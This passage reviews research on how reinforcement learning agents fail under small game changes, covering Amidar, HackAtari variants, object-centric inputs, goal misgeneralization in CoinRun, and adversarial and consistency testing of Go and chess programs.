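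A deep Q-network turns an image into a list of numbers in its last hidden layer and uses that list to estimate values. The researchers also measured how far the lists for altered states were from those for training states. The distances were greatest for filled segments and random starts, where the agent played worst. They describe the agent as not "recognizing" these states. A network could also fail in the opposite way, by treating two states as the same when the difference between them matters.

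Lee also maps these internal lists in two dimensions, using a single game. States with filled segments, missing enemies and an added segment lay close to one another on the map, and a state's position depended mostly on how far the game had progressed. Lee concludes that the network distinguishes between different states but has difficulty relating new states to familiar ones. One game is weak evidence for this. The distances are stronger evidence, but they show only that unfamiliar representations and poor play occur together, not that one causes the other.

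### How much reward an altered game allows

The comparison agents, trained on the altered versions, help show whether a low reward means the game is harder. The agent trained with filled segments reached 77% of the baseline's normal reward, and the one trained with random starts reached 90%, so the same kind of network can learn to play both versions well. The baseline agent's 10% and 6% reflect what it learned in its own training and can't be explained by the game's difficulty or the network's limits.

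A comparison agent's score shows that at least that much reward is attainable, but a better player might earn far more. In this test, the agent trained with enemies removed reached only 14%, while the baseline agent earned 38% without ever having trained on a missing enemy, and the agent with 50 random opening actions earned 66%. The 14% score is therefore not evidence that Amidar becomes far harder with fewer enemies.

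The game's rules are a firmer basis for judging how much reward is attainable with enemies removed. The remaining enemies still move on the same schedule, so removing an enemy only removes chances to be caught. A player who repeats the baseline agent's usual moves will therefore survive at least as long as before and fill the same segments, earning at least 100% of the normal reward, apart from any points that depend on the enemies themselves. This makes the baseline agent's 62% loss a real failure. The 14% figure is informative only about the agent that was supposed to provide the standard.

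The paper does not explain why that agent did so badly. The variety of its training games is unlikely to be the reason, because there are only 30 ways to remove between one and four of five enemies. The agent trained on filled segments reached 77% with far more variety, since there are more than two million ways to choose four of 88 segments, before excluding adjacent ones. A single failed training run could explain the result. The agent still predicted its own poor returns accurately, with an average error of about 1% of its reward.

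By the same reasoning, 77% seems too low a standard for filled segments. An agent that repeats its usual moves on a board with up to four filled segments should lose little more than the reward for those segments.

### A learned path

Littman says the agent "learned a path" instead of principles. This is more likely in a deterministic game with a fixed start, because an agent that finds one good sequence of moves can repeat it in every game and won't be penalized in training for learning nothing else.

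The agent's moves must have depended on what was on the screen, including details irrelevant to the right move. If it had simply repeated a fixed list of moves, it would have earned the full reward with enemies removed and nearly the full reward with filled segments, but it earned 38% and 10%.

The agent may instead have learned which action to take at each familiar image along its path. A missing enemy or a full segment changes the image, so the agent no longer reliably takes the learned action. This would also fit the agent's recovery from 10 or 20 random actions, since a short detour leaves most of the board unchanged and the player can soon rejoin the path. Lee also suspected memorization, because saliency maps highlighted the displayed score more than the enemies.

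This kind of memorization is hard to prove from rewards alone. A direct test would compare the agent's moves after each edit with its moves at the same step of a normal game, but the published results do not include that comparison.

### Attempts at repair

The team tried three remedies that often help networks trained on labelled examples: more data, a smaller network and more varied data.

To test whether more training data helped, the researchers compared the agent after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 million training actions. The 2018 paper concludes that training until the reward levels off reduces generalization, while Lee says more cautiously in 2022 that it does not help. The figures better support Lee's claim. With filled segments, the agent's reward fell from 19% of the normal level at 20 million actions to 10% at 50 million. With an added segment, it rose from 38% to 62% over the same period,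 although it was 67% at one point in between.

Longer training made the agent much better at recovering from random actions, which took it slightly off its usual path, but brought no comparable progress on edited boards. After 10 random actions, the agent earned 17% when it had trained for 20 million actions and 100% when it had trained for 50 million. Over the same period, its reward in the unmodified game less than doubled, from 57% to 100%.

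Shrinking the network had mixed effects. The convolutional layers of a deep Q-network detect visual patterns in the frames, and its fully connected layers combine these into value estimates. Halving the size of the fully connected layers raised the reward from 38% to 50% with enemies removed and from 35% to 47% with an enemy shifted, but did little for filled segments (12%) or random starts (8%). Witty and colleagues judge this the most helpful reduction across their tests, and it is when all nine are taken together. But in each of the five tests on unreachable states, the agent did better with its last convolutional layer removed than with its fully connected layers halved, although removing that layer lowered its reward in the normal game by 13%. Halving the number of channels in the convolutional layers, so that they detect fewer patterns, worsened performance in four of these five tests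 and made no difference for filled segments.

The most successful remedy was to begin every training game with 50 random actions. It improved the reward in all the tests and in the unmodified game. The paper describes the gain as almost twofold for human starts and for every unreachable test. This is about right for four of the edits, where the reward rose by 74% to 100%, but the gain was only 24% with an added segment and 44% for human starts. Even after this training, the agent earned only 19% of the normal reward with filled segments and 12% from a random start, up from 6%.

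Random opening moves never remove an enemy or change the timetable, so exposure to such cases in training cannot explain the better results with missing and shifted enemies. *Explore-Go* (2024) offers a possible explanation. An agent that trains on more of the reachable states sees many different images in which the same action is right. It then has less chance to learn shortcuts, and may ignore irrelevant details when an experimenter changes them. On this account, an agent that has had to turn left with the player in many different places should pay less attention to the exact arrangement of the screen.

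The remedy's limits also make sense, because 50 random steps tend to leave the player near where it began and fill few segments. An agent that starts on the far side of the board, or with several distant segments already filled, still faces a state quite unlike those it saw in training.

In a separate experiment, Witty and colleagues tested whether the agents' visual features could be reused. They gave the enemies a new way of moving, based on the layout of the track around them, then froze each agent's convolutional layers and retrained only the fully connected ones for 25 million steps. Agents with random openings had played more robustly, but they had no consistent advantage in this test. Witty and colleagues contrast this with computer vision, where networks that generalize well tend to have features that transfer well to other tasks.

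### Other games and other algorithms

Amidar is one game, and every agent in the study was a variant of the deep Q-network. In the abstract of their 2021 journal version, Witty and colleagues say they focus on deep Q-networks, and they question only how far networks of that type learn general representations.

Varied training helps, but an agent can need a lot of variety. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the levels, so that an agent can train on some and be tested on others. Agents overfit even to surprisingly large sets of training levels, doing better on those levels than on new ones. These agents learned with PPO, a method that adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from value estimates, so the problem is not confined to deep Q-networks.

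Littman later compared a deep Q-network with PPO on CoinRun levels of medium difficulty. The deep Q-network handled new levels, but less well than PPO. PPO had 50 million training steps and the deep Q-network only 20 million, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method generalizes better. High prediction error was again associated with failure, and with enough training data the errors were no larger on new levels than in training. The new CoinRun levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so this was a milder test than editing an Amidar board, but the results suggest that the Amidar agent failed partly because its training game never varied.

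The Amidar figures also describe only one trained agent per set-up, and another run of the same training might have produced an agent with different weaknesses. Avery, Kenney and colleagues studied this variation in *Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained ten agents with each of eight algorithms on Amidar, Breakout and Space Invaders, changing only incidental details such as the random seed. They applied dozens of edits to 30 states from each game and measured how much the ten agents agreed on the next action.

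Agreement between agents is measured by R = 1 − d/log₂(N), where N is the number of agents and d is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The divergence is 0 when all the agents choose the same action and grows as their choices spread out. If five of ten agents go left and the other five go right, d is 1 and R is about 0.7. A high R does not imply competence, since some barely trained agents had high values because they all repeated the same default action.

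After an edit, the agents that scored highest in the normal game typically agreed with one another less than middling agents did. In Amidar, the best performer was Rainbow, a later and stronger descendant of the deep Q-network, and its agents agreed only moderately. One agent's response to a filled segment is therefore weak evidence of how another agent trained the same way will respond. Avery and colleagues compared actions but did not measure the resulting reward, so their results do not show whether agents trained with the other algorithms would have kept more of their reward on an edited Amidar board.

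## Simplified Atari games played by agents and by people

Witty and colleagues used other trained agents to find out how much reward an edited Amidar board allowed, and one of those agents played worse than the agent under test. Blüml and colleagues instead had people play the original and altered games. If people score at least as well on the altered game, greater difficulty is unlikely to explain a drop in an agent's score. Most earlier tests had made games harder, so people would have struggled too, and a drop in an agent's score was difficult to interpret.

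### Variants made by editing memory

The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, where a running game stores data such as the positions of its objects. An earlier project, OCAtari, mapped memory cells to the objects they describe. *HackAtari* (2024), the paper that introduced the editing tool, uses this map to change a game without its source code. Some of the tool's functions run when a game starts, some run at every step, and others change the reward. A lasting change usually needs a function that runs at every step, because the game's own code keeps overwriting the same cells.

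In Freeway, the player moves a chicken up and down across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. The *StoppedCars* variant stops the traffic, so holding the joystick up should earn the best possible score. In Kangaroo, the player climbs ladders to rescue a young kangaroo while monkeys attack, and *NoDanger* removes the monkeys. *ShiftedShields*, which moves the shields in Space Invaders slightly sideways, barely changes the meaning of the scene. *StoppedCars* and *NoDanger* do change it, but they should make the game easier.

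A lower score after such a change is not always a failure. Punching a monkey in Kangaroo earns points, so NoDanger removes a source of reward along with the danger. An agent that had relied on those points would score lower even if it climbed as well as before. This problem does not arise in Freeway, because stopping the cars takes away no points.

The tool also restricts which changes are possible. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) point out in *JAXtari* that memory editing can change only what the game stores in memory, and that it mostly disables parts of a game's behaviour. For example, it cannot move the ladders in Kangaroo, because the game does not store their positions in memory. The HackAtari results are therefore better evidence of how agents respond to losing something familiar, such as moving traffic, than of how they respond to something new.

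### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down and scores a point when the other side misses the ball. The first side to reach 21 points wins, so an agent's final margin lies between −21 and 21. The built-in opponent follows the ball's height with its paddle, so an agent can use either the ball or the opponent's paddle to judge roughly where to move, much as in the constructed paddle game described earlier. The opponent's paddle matches the ball's height less closely in Pong, where the opponent sometimes arrives too late and loses the point.

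Trained agents win Pong by the maximum margin of 21 points. Blüml and colleagues made importance maps (also called saliency maps), which highlighted the ball and both paddles. People would probably name the same three objects as the ones that matter in the game, so neither the score nor the maps gave reason for suspicion.

The researchers then froze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. This makes the ball no harder for a person to return, and it makes the opponent easier to beat because its paddle starts late for its next return. The agents began to miss. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average margin of agents trained with PPO on greyscale frames fell from 21 to −4.38, roughly equivalent to losing a game 21 to 17. The agents still returned many balls, either because they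 also used the ball's position or because the frozen paddle happened to be at a useful height.

This kind of network can learn to play the altered game well. According to Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, the 2024 HackAtari work had already shown that agents trained directly on the variants score as well on them as ordinary agents do on the original.

Agents whose rules a person can read provide evidence that the agents did follow the opponent's paddle. Freezing the paddle is not enough to show this, because it produces combinations of ball and paddle that were absent from training, and a network might respond to them erratically without having relied on the paddle in any consistent way. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes readable agents called SCoBots. A SCoBot lists the objects on the screen, computes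 relations between them, such as distances, and chooses its action from those relations. When the researchers inspected the rules of a Pong agent, they found that it based its moves on the opponent's paddle. They could then delete the opponent from the list of objects and train the agent to play without it.

The importance maps could not have settled the question, because they do not show how the network uses a region. A map will highlight both the ball and the opponent's paddle whether the agent takes its target height from that paddle and its timing from the ball, or follows the ball and uses the opponent's position only to plan its next shot.

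In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained PPO agents on six Atari games and made saliency maps by blurring patches of the screen. They compared these maps with a model of where expert players look, fitted to eye-tracking data. The average correlation rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 afterwards, closely in step with the agents' scores. A correlation of 1 was not achievable in practice, because the gaze model's own correlation with people's real eye movements was only 0.56.

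Training therefore made the agents' maps modestly more like human gaze. Even a much higher correlation would not have exposed the shortcut in Pong, because a person would also watch the misleading paddle. Guo and colleagues found that five agents trained with different random seeds had nearly identical maps, with an average correlation of 0.92. This agreement does not show that the agents learned a sound rule, because they could all have learned the same shortcut.

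### Agents' scores and players' scores

Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 games and about 30 variants (their text gives both 30 and 32). The agents trained for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play at the console's 60 frames per second. The games repeated the agent's previous action at random moments, so an agent could not succeed by replaying a fixed sequence of moves.

People played 15 of the variants. The clearest comparison on these is with agents trained by IMPALA, a method in which many copies of an agent gather experience for one central learner. These agents lost more than half of their score on 10 of the 15 variants, while average human scores rose on 13. At least 8 of the agents' 10 large losses therefore came on variants where average human scores rose.

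The human average for each game comes from only a few players. The researchers kept 128 of the 160 people who completed the study, although another passage gives the number as 134. Either number means about nine people per game if the groups were of similar size, so one gifted or distracted player can shift a game's average. The pattern across the 15 games is much more reliable than the result for any one of them.

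### Novices who were still learning

The human players were novices who kept learning while they played the altered version, so a player who misjudged the new situation could try something else in the next round. The agents' networks were fixed once testing began, so they could not learn from their mistakes. The human score therefore reflects both the skill players brought to the altered version and what they learned while playing it.

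Novices also had more room to improve. A beginner who loses most points in Pong can do better on an easier version, but an agent that already wins 21–0 cannot. Part of the contrast between people's rising scores and agents' falling scores therefore comes from how well each played the original game.

The players had one more advantage over the agents, which could not read. A sample instruction screen in the study described what had changed, so players did not have to discover, for example, that the cars would stand still.

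The researchers could make the comparison more even by scoring people only on their first attempt at the altered game, without telling them about the change. They could also let the agents train on the altered game for the 15 minutes that people played it. With standard methods, this would probably help the agents little, because 15 minutes is 54,000 frames, or about 1/3,700 of their original training.

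These objections apply mainly to the claim in the study's title, that deep reinforcement learning agents "are not even close to human intelligence". They weaken the argument about difficulty much less, because it requires only that the altered games be no harder than the originals. The human data are hardly needed for Freeway, because under its rules stopped cars cannot make crossing harder unless one blocks the way. The study is still a preprint, which Blüml and colleagues presented at two workshops in 2025.

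How easy a game is for a person also depends on their prior knowledge. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They built a small platform game with ladders, a key, a door and enemies, and asked people online to finish it, which usually took about two minutes. The researchers then changed the game's appearance but not its rules. When plain coloured blocks replaced recognisable objects, people took more than twice as long. They took over 20 minutes when the game hid several kinds of familiar information at once, so that they could no longer tell what was an object or which things were alike.

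People can still use their everyday knowledge in the HackAtari variants. A stopped car still looks like a car, and people know without practice that it is less dangerous than a moving one. An agent that learned Freeway from scratch has only seen moving cars and has no such expectation. Human scores are the right standard if the goal is an agent that copes with whatever people find easy, but they are less suitable for judging what an agent could have worked out from its own training. Agents trained directly on each variant are a better guide to that, though they show only that the variant is learnable, not that the original game contained enough information to prepare for it.

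Changes that would baffle people could favour the agents. Fresh agents trained on a scrambled version of Dubey's game would start with no familiar meanings for the scrambling to remove, so the gap in learning speed between people and agents might shrink considerably. HackAtari contains no such variants, because the study was designed to find changes that people handle well.

### Rebuilt games in 2026

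Delfosse and colleagues, from the same laboratory in Darmstadt, later rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that experimenters can edit the rules directly instead of overwriting memory. They trained PPO agents on the unmodified versions of 15 games, with three training runs per game, then tested them on modified versions without further training. Scores mostly fell and rarely improved.

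The paper's modifications do much more than simplify the games. Besides changing colours and moving ladders, an experimenter can punish the player for punching or turn bonuses into penalties. No agent could tell from an unchanged picture that a bonus now subtracts points, so a drop in score after that modification doesn't show whether the agent relies on shortcuts. A person would also lose points on the first few bonuses, but would then stop collecting them. The paper's main chart combines the modifications in a broad average, which makes it weaker evidence about easy changes than the original study, and none of the paper's experiments includes human players.

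Delfosse and colleagues report that agents trained on the rewritten games learned the same shortcuts in games such as Kangaroo and Bank Heist. Because the rewritten games use entirely new code, this rules out a quirk of the old emulator or of memory editing as the cause of the failures. They also report that agents cannot simply be moved from one version of a game to the other, because small differences in implementation are enough to disrupt their play. A person comparing the two versions side by side would consider many of those differences irrelevant.

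This study extends the original with the same methods and several of the same authors, so it isn't an independent replication. The human comparison still depends on the 2025 experiment.

### Lists of objects in place of pixels

One proposed fix is to give the agent objects instead of raw pixels. If a program first extracts the cars, paddles and ladders, the background colour cannot mislead the agent, and it might learn rules about the objects. In tests by Blüml and colleagues, SCoBots and other object-based agents coped with colour changes but still performed worse under most gameplay changes.

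Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues compared several ways of presenting objects to agents. Their method, OCCAM, blanks out everything except the detected objects and passes the resulting picture to an ordinary convolutional network. In the most detailed version, each object keeps its appearance. Other versions replace each object with a white box, shade the box by object type, or put each type in a separate picture. Some agents instead received only a list of each object's properties, such as position and size. All the agents learned with PPO and reached a perfect margin in the original Pong. The table gives their average margins when the opponent froze and when it was hidden from the agent's input.

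| What the agent receives | Original Pong | Opponent freezes | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale frames | 21 | −4.38 | not given |
| Objects on a blank background | 21 | 20.00 | 21 |
| White boxes | 21 | 11.25 | 21 |
| Boxes shaded by type | 21 | 8.25 | 21 |
| One picture per type | 21 | 12.44 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21.00 | −20.88 |

The agents with the list of properties had the ball's exact coordinates, but they still lost every point when the opponent froze. The list makes the opponent's height as easy to read as the ball's, so it doesn't discourage the shortcut of relying on the opponent's height. The SCoBots avoided this shortcut only after a person noticed the opponent in their rules and removed it.

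Agents trained on pictures of boxes played perfectly with the opponent hidden, so they could find the ball's height from the ball itself. Yet they did worse when the opponent was visible and stood still, so its paddle still influenced them. An agent can therefore play well when a cue is hidden and still fail when the cue is misleading. The results also varied widely between runs, although all of these agents had the same perfect score in training. For white boxes, the reported interval runs from −2 to 20, so some agents were barely affected and others did little better than those trained on full frames.

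Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues attribute the improvement to two built-in tendencies. The masks direct the network to objects, and convolutional layers favour things that lie close together, such as the ball and the paddle it bounces off. The second tendency cannot explain the difference by itself, because the agents trained on greyscale frames also used convolutional layers. Pong also has little background for the masks to remove. Each input had only a few training runs, so the cause of the improvement remains uncertain.

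Removing the background can even create a new weakness. In River Raid, the player flies along a river and must not hit its banks. The masks delete the banks, but agents trained with masks scored about as well on the normal game as agents that saw the full frames. On a variant called *Linear River*, the agents with full frames lost about 15% of their score, while those with masks lost between 63% and 67%. The masked agents could not see the river, so they had presumably learned its course from the objects along it or from where it usually turned, which no longer helped once the river changed.

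Position can also matter in a way that an agent has to learn many times over. In Asterix, the player moves between rows to collect objects. An agent that receives screen coordinates gets different numbers for a cauldron just to its right in the top row and one just to its right in the bottom row, although the correct move is the same. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, subtract the player's position from that of every object:

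Δpᵢ = pᵢ − p_player

They treat velocities in the same way. If everything in the scene shifts by the same amount, the differences stay the same, so the agent receives an identical input and chooses its action from the same probabilities as before. The input design therefore guarantees robustness to this type of change, regardless of training.

They measured robustness as the share of performance that an agent retains:

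(r_variant − r_min) / (r_original − r_min)

where r_min is the lowest possible return. Subtracting it is necessary in a game such as Pong, where scores can be negative. By this measure, an agent whose margin falls from 21 to −4.38 retains (−4.38 + 21)/(21 + 21), or about 40%.

On the HackAtari variants, a transformer network given relative positions lost 4% of its performance, while the same network given screen coordinates lost 30%. Relative positions also improved play on the original games. Across 13 games, the network's typical score was 1.10 with relative positions and 0.54 with screen coordinates, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score. An agent trained on pixels, with no object information, scored 0.69, higher than the network with screen coordinates.

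These are the best results yet for this repair, but they do not show that it works for gameplay changes in general. Derstroff and colleagues asked about robustness to spatial changes, such as shifted scenes and moved platforms, which relative positions should handle best. The guarantee does not cover stopping the cars in Freeway, which alters their relative velocities, or an agent's reliance on the opponent in Pong. An agent that moves until the opponent's relative height is zero is using the same shortcut as before, and relative positions make that shortcut simpler to express.

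The method also needs an accurate list of objects, which the experiments took from the console's memory. Someone also has to choose the reference object. In Tag, a purpose-built game in which the agent chases one target among moving distractors, the network handled numbers of distractors not seen in training. But the benefit depended on choosing a reference object that mattered for the agent's decisions.

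### Varied levels and the wrong goal

The other proposed repair is to vary the training game, as the level generators of CoinRun and Procgen do. In CoinRun, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues still detected overfitting when agents trained on 16,000 levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced the 16 Procgen games and found that in some of them agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do equally well on new ones. Because enough levels did close the gap between training levels and new ones, variety is the better supported of the two repairs, at least when the new levels come from the same generator.

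A level generator varies only the features its designer chose to vary. In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps to the right past obstacles and earns its reward by touching a coin. The obstacles differ from level to level, but the coin is always at the far end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then put the coin somewhere else. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

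Training on more levels with the coin at the end would not have taught the agents to seek the coin, since running to the end earns the same reward in those levels. Training on varied levels had made the agents better at reaching the end, which was the wrong goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in as few as 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often. This is encouraging because a small share of levels that separated the coin from the end was enough in practice, although a theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues allows a proxy goal to survive when such levels are rare.

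In another of their experiments, agents opened chests with keys and earned a reward for each chest. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers kept the same objects but included more keys than chests, the agents went on collecting keys they had no use for.

A designer who knows about a shortcut can change the training games to discourage it, for example by moving the coin, or by freezing the opponent's paddle in some games. The rebuilt Atari games run fast enough that Delfosse and colleagues can train an agent from pixels for 100 million steps in less than an hour, so they can test a suspected shortcut and retrain within a day. But someone has to suspect the shortcut first, and nobody had reason to in Pong, where the agent had a perfect score and a sensible-looking importance map.

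## Searching for harmless changes that cause blunders in board games

An automated search can find failures that nobody suspects by trying thousands of altered positions and keeping any that make the agent blunder. Board games suit this method because a computer can generate many legal positions and a stronger program can check the agent's moves.

In the Amidar and Atari tests, experimenters chose a type of change in advance and measured the agent's average score. A search establishes only that at least one failing position exists among the candidates. Suppose that each of 600,000 candidates has an independent chance q of causing a blunder. The chance that at least one does is

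1 − (1 − q)^600,000

If q is 1 in 100,000, the formula gives 99.8%. This is only a rough guide because real blunders cluster in similar positions, but a search can still succeed nearly every time against an agent that would almost never fail on a single candidate picked at random.

### Adding stones to a Go position

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. They capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Lan and colleagues attacked four open-source programs modelled on AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. The network in such a program outputs a *policy*, which gives each move a probability, and a *value*, which estimates the win rate. A tree search then explores possible continuations, concentrating on moves to which the policy gives high probability. The number of simulations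 measures how much the search explores.

The attack adds one or two stones to positions from a recorded game. To add one, it places a stone and has the other side pass, so the same player is still to move. To add two, it places one of each colour. KataGo, the strongest of the four programs, serves as the examiner and checks these changes using 800 simulations. Its win-rate estimate V may differ by at most 0.1 between the original position s and the altered position s′. The same margin is used to test whether an added stone is "meaningless", which means no more useful than a pass.

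A *value attack* makes the program misjudge who is winning, and a *policy attack* makes it choose a losing move. Let a be the program's move in the original position, a′ its move in the altered one, and Q the examiner's win rate after a given move. A policy attack requires

|Q(s, a) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15 and |Q(s′, a′) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5

The program must play sensibly before the change and lose at least 50 percentage points of win rate after it, for example by falling from 90% to 40%.

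The added stones might change which move is right, so Lan and colleagues also require that the original move still be good in the altered position and that the new move be bad in the original one. A person can then check the result by comparing the two moves, which is much easier than finding the best move unaided.

### A missed capture

The paper's first example comes from a game that AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Black is to move, and KataGo with 50 simulations plays at E1, which kills a group of white stones. The attack adds two meaningless stones, at B19 and P1. KataGo then plays at E11, a mistake that amateur players can recognize. The move saves four black stones but gives up the much larger gain at E1.

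The tree search does not correct the mistake because the network now gives E1 a very low probability. After 50 simulations, the search still has not identified E1 as a good move.

The order of moves also matters, because the network uses the latest moves as well as the board, and the added stones count as the latest moves. When KataGo's input also included White's last move before the added stones, at E3, even the network without tree search chose E1. The attack therefore changes both the stones on the board and the record of recent play. A person looking at the board could find the capture without knowing which stone was played last.

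As a partial remedy, Lan and colleagues averaged the network's move probabilities over two orderings of the recent moves. On the AlphaGo Zero games, this reduced the success rate of one-stone policy attacks on the bare network from 84% to 58%, and of two-stone attacks from 100% to 89%. The record of recent moves therefore explains only some of the failures.

### Success rates and the effect of tree search

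An attack on a game succeeds if it finds one bad position in it. The main tests used 99 games played by programs and human professionals, with an average of about 600,000 candidate positions per game. Adding two stones led KataGo's network, used without search, to choose a losing move in 92% of games, and the other three networks to do so in 96% or 97%. When the move had to lower the chance of winning by at least 70 percentage points, the rates fell to between 82% and 93%.

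The number of positions an attack has to search gives some idea of how rare the failures are. The policy attack on KataGo evaluated an average of 128,000 positions per game, while the value attack on CGI, the most easily misled program, needed about 40. CGI's value errors must therefore be common among the positions searched.

Tree search protected KataGo only when it was fairly long. The table gives the share of 19 AlphaGo Zero games in which the attack found a losing move.

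| KataGo's simulations | One added stone | Two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (bare network) | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

According to the abstract of the Go study, KataGo with 50 simulations played a losing move in 58% of these games. In the results, however, 58% is the success rate of the value attack, and the rate for losing moves is 68%, or 13 of 19 games. Both rates come from a small sample, and the experiment tested KataGo with at most 50 simulations, while the examiner used 800.

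*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) likewise found that AlphaZero's policy and value networks have failures that tree search hides. Testing only the complete program can therefore miss faults in the networks. But people normally use the complete program, so results for the networks alone exaggerate the risk to users.

Three amateurs checked 100 of the examples. They quickly confirmed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them, and accepted the rest after longer thought and discussion. The abstract instead applies the 90% figure to obviously inferior moves. The amateurs confirmed all the errors by bare networks but only 70% of those by programs with tree search, whose mistakes were subtler. Because they had the original move for comparison, the study does not show that they would have found the right move themselves.

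### Chess positions that should receive the same evaluation

The Go attack relies on an examiner, which is normally stronger than the program under test. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looks for errors without an examiner. It gives a chess program two positions that must have the same value under the rules. If the program's evaluations differ widely, at least one is wrong, although the test does not identify which.

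Their main subject was Leela Chess Zero, which plays better than any person. It rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. They used four checks:

- *Board transformations.* Rotating or reflecting the board should change nothing if there are no pawns and no castling rights.
- *Position mirroring.* Exchanging White's and Black's set-ups, along with the turn to move, should leave the player to move with the same prospects.
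- *Forced moves.* If only one move is legal, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- *Recommended moves.* Playing the program's own best move should hardly change its evaluation.

The table shows how often two evaluations differed by more than a given amount when Leela examined 400 positions in its tree search.

| Check | Positions tested | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
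| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Leela was most consistent on mirrored positions, which came from a database of real games. The board transformations were tested on random, artificial positions without pawns, and each result is the largest difference across seven transformations. The higher failure rate there may therefore partly reflect the test's design. Small differences after recommended moves mean little, because a program can become slightly more certain as a game progresses.

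The large differences are real errors. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed White to force checkmate. After the move, Leela's estimate fell to 0%. Stockfish, a chess program that uses a different kind of tree search, also failed every consistency check in some cases, although most of its evaluations were consistent.

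More tree search reduced Leela's failures, but less than proportionally. Examining eight times as many positions cut the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6.

Fluri and colleagues also generated pawnless positions with a genetic algorithm instead of at random. The algorithm repeatedly modifies the positions that cause the largest inconsistencies. When Leela examined 1,600 positions per evaluation, differences above 0.5 occurred in 0.05% of the random positions and 0.2% to 0.5% of the algorithm's positions. But differences above 0.05 were less common with the algorithm, occurring in about 9% of its positions and 15% of the random ones. These rates depend on how the experimenter generates positions, so they do not measure how often Leela errs in real games.

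Passing the checks would not make a program good at chess. A program that rated every position 0 would pass all four.

### Making a state easier

Software engineers call this approach *metamorphic testing*. It checks the relation between two outputs when neither can be checked alone. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the example of a program that computes factorials. If the program returns r for n, it should return r·(n + 1) for n + 1.

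Agents are harder to test this way because different actions can be equally good. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares whole runs instead of single actions. In the paper, a state t is a *relaxation* of s if any policy that avoids failure from s can be adapted to avoid it from t under the same random events. Removing a car from the road ahead produces a relaxation, because any driving decisions that avoid a crash with the car there also avoid one without it.

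Write P(π, s) for the probability that policy π fails from state s, and P*(s) for the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve. If the agent fails more often from the easier state t than from s, then

P*(t) ≤ P*(s) ≤ P(π, s) < P(π, t)

Some other policy must therefore do better from t, so the agent's excess failures there are avoidable. The earlier argument about missing enemies in Amidar works the same way, because the player could survive by repeating its usual moves. The test measures failure, not score, so it avoids the problem in Kangaroo, where removing the monkeys also removes points.

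Eniser and colleagues tested three trained agents. They removed or added cars for an agent driving on a two-lane highway, lowered or raised the ground for one landing a spacecraft, and smoothed or roughened the terrain for a two-legged walker. On the highway, they could calculate the best possible policy and check their metamorphic test against it. In an average run, they found 589 faulty states by exact calculation and 553 with the metamorphic test, even though the agent had trained well.

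Counting crashes alone would have been misleading, because at least half of the spacecraft's failures were unavoidable. The random moves used to create test states had left it in positions from which it could not recover.

The method can miss faults, because an agent that crashes equally often from both states passes the test. It can also report false faults when the environment is random. Eniser and colleagues estimated each failure probability from only 50 runs and compared each state with up to 500 harder ones, so some differences could be due to chance. They also used a stricter comparison that gave both runs the same random events. In the spacecraft game, 98% of the faults found this way also appeared when they compared failure rates over repeated runs.

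A designer still has to know which changes make a task easier. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) automated this step for planning problems with an explicit formal model. Its tests found faults much faster than existing search-based tests.

### Training against a known attack in Go

A rare failure matters more if an opponent can steer the game into it, because the failure then becomes frequent. Lan and colleagues could not steer a real game into the positions they found, but by late 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues had trained an opponent that could lead KataGo into positions where it blunders. Amateurs could easily beat this opponent, but it won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move. Its *cyclic attack* leads KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to protect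 from capture.

Developers can add such positions to a program's training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests how well this works. The attackers play whole games with legal moves rather than editing positions, but the results are directly relevant to semantic changes. Successful attacks differ in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People find all these variants about equally easy to defend against, so a program that had learned the general danger should cope with new ones.

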